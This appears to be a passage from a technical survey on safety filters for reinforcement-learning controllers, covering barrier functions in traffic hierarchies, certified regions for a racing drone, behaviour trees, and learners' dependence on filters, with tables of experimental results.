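Ahmad and colleagues built barrier functions into the skills of their traffic hierarchy. Each vehicle's upper layer chooses among five skills: cruising, speeding up, slowing down, and changing lanes left or right. At every step, the chosen skill solves a small optimisation problem to set steering and acceleration. The solution must satisfy barrier conditions for nearby vehicles, the edges of the road and fixed obstacles. Learning adjusts the parameters of this problem, including how cautiously the vehicle approaches each limit.

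The system trained with 15 to 40 vehicles in each of five road layouts. The table shows the percentage of vehicles that reached their destinations. The second column gives the best of four other learning methods, and the last two give results for altered versions of the hierarchy.

| Road layout | Best other method | Full hierarchy | Skills chosen at random | Road-edge conditions randomly switched off half the time |
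|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | 48 | 99 | 94 | 91 |
| Intersection | 73 | 97 | 86 | 80 |
| Roundabout | 85 | 99 | 68 | 60 |
| Bottleneck | 75 | 99 | 65 | 55 |
| Tollgate | 11 | 99 | 91 | 92 |

The random-choice results show the benefit of placing safety in the lower layer. At least 65 per cent of the vehicles arrived even when the upper layer had learned nothing. Switching off the road-edge conditions lowered success in every layout, which is fairly direct evidence that they matter. Ahmad and colleagues also replaced the skills with a conventional controller that had no barrier conditions, and success fell to zero in four layouts and to 14 per cent in the fifth. That result is harder to interpret because the test changed the whole skill controller.

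Under their theorem, vehicles stay safe if they start safe and keep satisfying the barrier conditions. However, when they narrowed the lanes from 3.5 to 3.25 m, success at the intersection fell to 90 per cent, and in some of the failures vehicles hit the edge of the road. Such failures may occur because the theorem covers only the simplified vehicle model used in the barrier conditions, while the simulator computes a vehicle's motion in more detail.

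### Trusting a policy inside a certified region

A filter can also determine where a learned policy is used. *From Global to Local* (Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues, 2026) does this for a simulated drone that has to overtake an opponent and pass through a gate first. A policy trained by reinforcement learning flies the drone in regions where tests support it, and a conventional planner takes over elsewhere.

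To find a first certified region, the system simulates flights from pairs of nearby starting states and measures how far they drift apart. It certifies a state only if the policy's predicted flight has a large enough safety margin to absorb that drift. During the race, the system chooses a controller as follows:

1. If the drone is already ahead of the opponent and lined up with the gate, the planner keeps it there.
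2. If the drone is in the certified region, the learned policy flies it.
3. Otherwise, the system tries to certify a small region around the nearest point on the boundary. It simulates the policy from random states there and shrinks the region until a new sample contains no failures. If the drone is inside, the learned policy flies it.
4. If the drone is still outside, the planner steers it towards a certified region. There is no safety guarantee until it arrives.

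The number of simulated starts comes from the formula

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d)

where ε is the accepted risk, β is the chance that the certificate itself is wrong, and d is the number of quantities to be determined. With ε = 0.1, β = 0.001 and d = 1, N is about 158.

A 10 per cent risk is high for a safety certificate, and it applies only to states drawn in the same way as the test sample. As with the controller for crossing the hall, a policy can do well on average and still fail from some states, and it will fail every time if the race always leads the drone to those states. Smith and colleagues make the same distinction. They use the certificates to guide switching and do not claim to bound the risk of a whole flight.

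In tests from 500 starting states, the system succeeded more often than the learned policy alone, and more often than either a planner or another learned policy with a barrier filter. But choosing an action took an average of 125.6 milliseconds on a powerful desktop computer, and the drone needed a new action every 100 milliseconds, so the system was too slow for a real drone, at least on that computer.

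### Adding a neural controller to a behaviour tree

The filters described so far protect the machine but do not ensure that it finishes its task. Sprague and Ögren (2018), in *Adding Neural Network Controllers to Behavior Trees without Destroying Performance Guarantees*, address both. A behaviour tree is a control program that checks a set of conditions many times a second, in a fixed order, to decide which part of the program runs. Their tree has three branches:

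- If the machine is too close to danger, an emergency controller runs.
- Otherwise, if the neural controller has used up its time limit, a conventional controller runs.
- Otherwise, the neural controller runs.

Sprague and Ögren prove that this tree stays safe and reaches its goal in a limited time, whatever the neural controller does, as long as the other parts meet certain conditions. The emergency controller needs a safety margin wider than the distance the machine can travel between checks. For a robot that moves at 2 m/s and checks ten times a second, that distance is 0.2 m. The emergency controller must also hand over in a state from which the conventional controller can reach the goal without triggering another emergency.

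Without this last condition, the emergency controller could move a robot just outside the danger zone and the conventional controller could drive it back in, and this could repeat forever. Sprague and Ögren prevent this by using two thresholds. In their example, a cart balances a pole, and the emergency controller takes over when the cart strays too far from the centre. It gives up control only once the cart is almost at rest near the centre.

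The neural controller learned to swing the pole up by imitating 354,918 examples of optimal control. It did not use reinforcement learning, but the proof does not depend on how the controller learned. The table compares the controllers in simulation.

| Controller | Time to reach the goal | Total control effort |
|---|---|---|
| Neural controller alone | 10.3 s | 3.73 |
| Conventional controller alone | 20.2 s | 8.40 |
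| Behaviour tree with both | 14.8 s | 4.48 |

With the guarantee, the swing-up took about 4.5 seconds longer than with the neural controller alone. Part of this delay may come from the time limit, which in one of the runs shown was 10 seconds, slightly less than the neural controller needed to finish.

### When learners depend on the filter

Filters can also protect a machine during training, but the learner may then rely on them. To measure this reliance, Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 controllers, with ten random starting points for each of 88 set-ups. The controllers learned either to balance the pendulum or to dock one spacecraft with another in two or three dimensions. The docking spacecraft had to obey a speed limit, which was about 0.4 m/s at 100 m away and fell as the spacecraft got closer.

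The table shows success rates in per cent for PPO, a common reinforcement learning method, trained with a Simplex filter that simulates its backup controller. Some learners also received a penalty each time the filter intervened.

| Task | Penalty for interventions | Tested with the filter | Tested without the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100 | 100 |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100 | 100 |
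| Docking, 2D | No | 92 | 34 |
| Docking, 2D | Yes | 73 | 46 |
| Docking, 3D | No | 50 | 44 |
| Docking, 3D | Yes | 89 | 92 |

Dependence on the filter was clearest in two-dimensional docking without a penalty, where removing the filter cut the success rate from 92 to 34 per cent. The penalty reduced dependence but did not always prevent it. Results also varied between learners with the same set-up, so Hamilton and colleagues conclude that training with a filter always carries a risk of dependence.

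Success rates can hide a learner's dependence on the filter. In one experiment, which used a Simplex filter with a precomputed boundary, learners trained without a penalty docked in 85 per cent of tests with the filter and 83 per cent without it. But without the filter, they broke the speed limit in about 155 of 230 steps on average. Learners trained with the penalty broke it in about one step of 703 and docked in 89 per cent of tests.

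Hamilton and colleagues also trained learners without a filter and penalised them for breaking safety rules. These learners were consistently among the best when tested without a filter. However, they had to break the rules to learn from the penalty, which is acceptable in a simulator but may not be on a real machine.

### Keeping the filter on

Later work often treats the filter as a permanent part of the machine. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) acknowledges that a learner may come to depend on its filter, but argues that this is not a problem if the filter stays on.

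*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gives this approach a theoretical basis by treating the filter as part of the learner's environment. If the filter blocks every action that would lead to an unavoidable failure and changes no others, a learner trained and used with it can eventually perform as well as the best safe policy. Any method that converges in ordinary environments of this kind also converges with the filter. In simulated tests, learners with the filter had no safety violations during training, and their final performance matched or exceeded that of learners without one.

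The theorem assumes that a perfect filter exists and never changes, and it gives no upper bound on how long learning takes. The wall filter is far from perfect in this sense because it slows a robot that could have stopped in time. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) approximates a perfect filter with a learned one. The filter searches for an action that a neural network rates as safe and that is as close as possible to the policy's choice. If it finds none, it uses a learned fallback policy. Training with the same filter teaches the policy to avoid unnecessary interventions. But the filter still allows an unsafe action if the network wrongly rates it as safe.

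*Learning When to Act* (2026) offers further evidence that filters can help learning. Its controllers choose an action and how long to wait before the next one, and longer waits count as better. Removing the filter and its penalty shortened the average wait from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds on a pendulum and from 0.281 to 0.222 seconds on a simulated quadrotor. The quadrotor also strayed further from its target state. Because the experiment removed the filter and the penalty together, it does not show which one helped more.

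### What a filter costs

A cautious filter can stop a system from completing its task. At the highest permitted speed, the robot needs six seconds to get from 2 m to 0.1 m from the wall, and it can never touch a charging point at the wall. Raising κ from 0.5 to 2 per second cuts the time to 1.5 seconds but allows an approach at 4 m/s, which leaves less room for errors and delays. In the traffic simulation, fixing the skills' parameters at extreme values reduced success to 52 per cent in one layout and zero in the other four, although these parameters affected more than the barrier conditions.

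*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that excessive caution does the most harm where the task offers high rewards. Its method trains the safety filter before the task policy, and trains it more from high-reward states where recovery still seems possible.

A filter that intervenes too often can also take over the task. In one version of the pendulum test in *Learning When to Act*, the learner could not choose how long to wait, and the filter intervened in 80.6 per cent of steps, so most of the control came from the backup. Oh and colleagues describe a related problem called chattering, in which a policy that does not account for the filter keeps proposing unsafe actions and the machine oscillates.

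Errors in the model or sensors undermine the guarantee, as they do with a proof. If a sensor overestimates the distance to the wall by 0.3 m, a robot that starts at a measured 2 m and always drives at the speed the filter permits still hits the wall after about 3.8 seconds. A margin of 0.3 m prevents this only if the error never exceeds the margin. The chemical plant in Yokkaichi kept its interlocks and emergency shutdown alongside the learned controller, so its safety did not depend on a single check.

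Filters also complicate learning in the layers above. If a filter limits speed to 1 m/s near a wall, commands of 1.5 and 3 m/s have the same result, so the upper layer does not learn to choose the slower one. Either command is dangerous if the filter is later removed. Penalizing the upper layer for interventions favors commands that need no correction.

Recording the filter's action in place of the learner's own worked badly for PPO. Learners trained this way kept the pendulum upright for all 200 steps with the filter, but for only about 65 on average without it. In two-dimensional docking with a precomputed boundary, they never succeeded, even with the filter. PPO learns by making the actions it chose more or less likely, and the filter's action may be one that its policy would almost never choose. *Safety Filtering While Training* therefore recommends storing the learner's original action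 for such methods.

In a hierarchy, an intervention by the filter can also make the lower layer miss its subgoal. Unless the status report includes the intervention, the upper layer may attribute the failure to a bad command or to the lower layer's lack of skill. Changing the filter later has the same effect on the upper layer as retraining the lower one.
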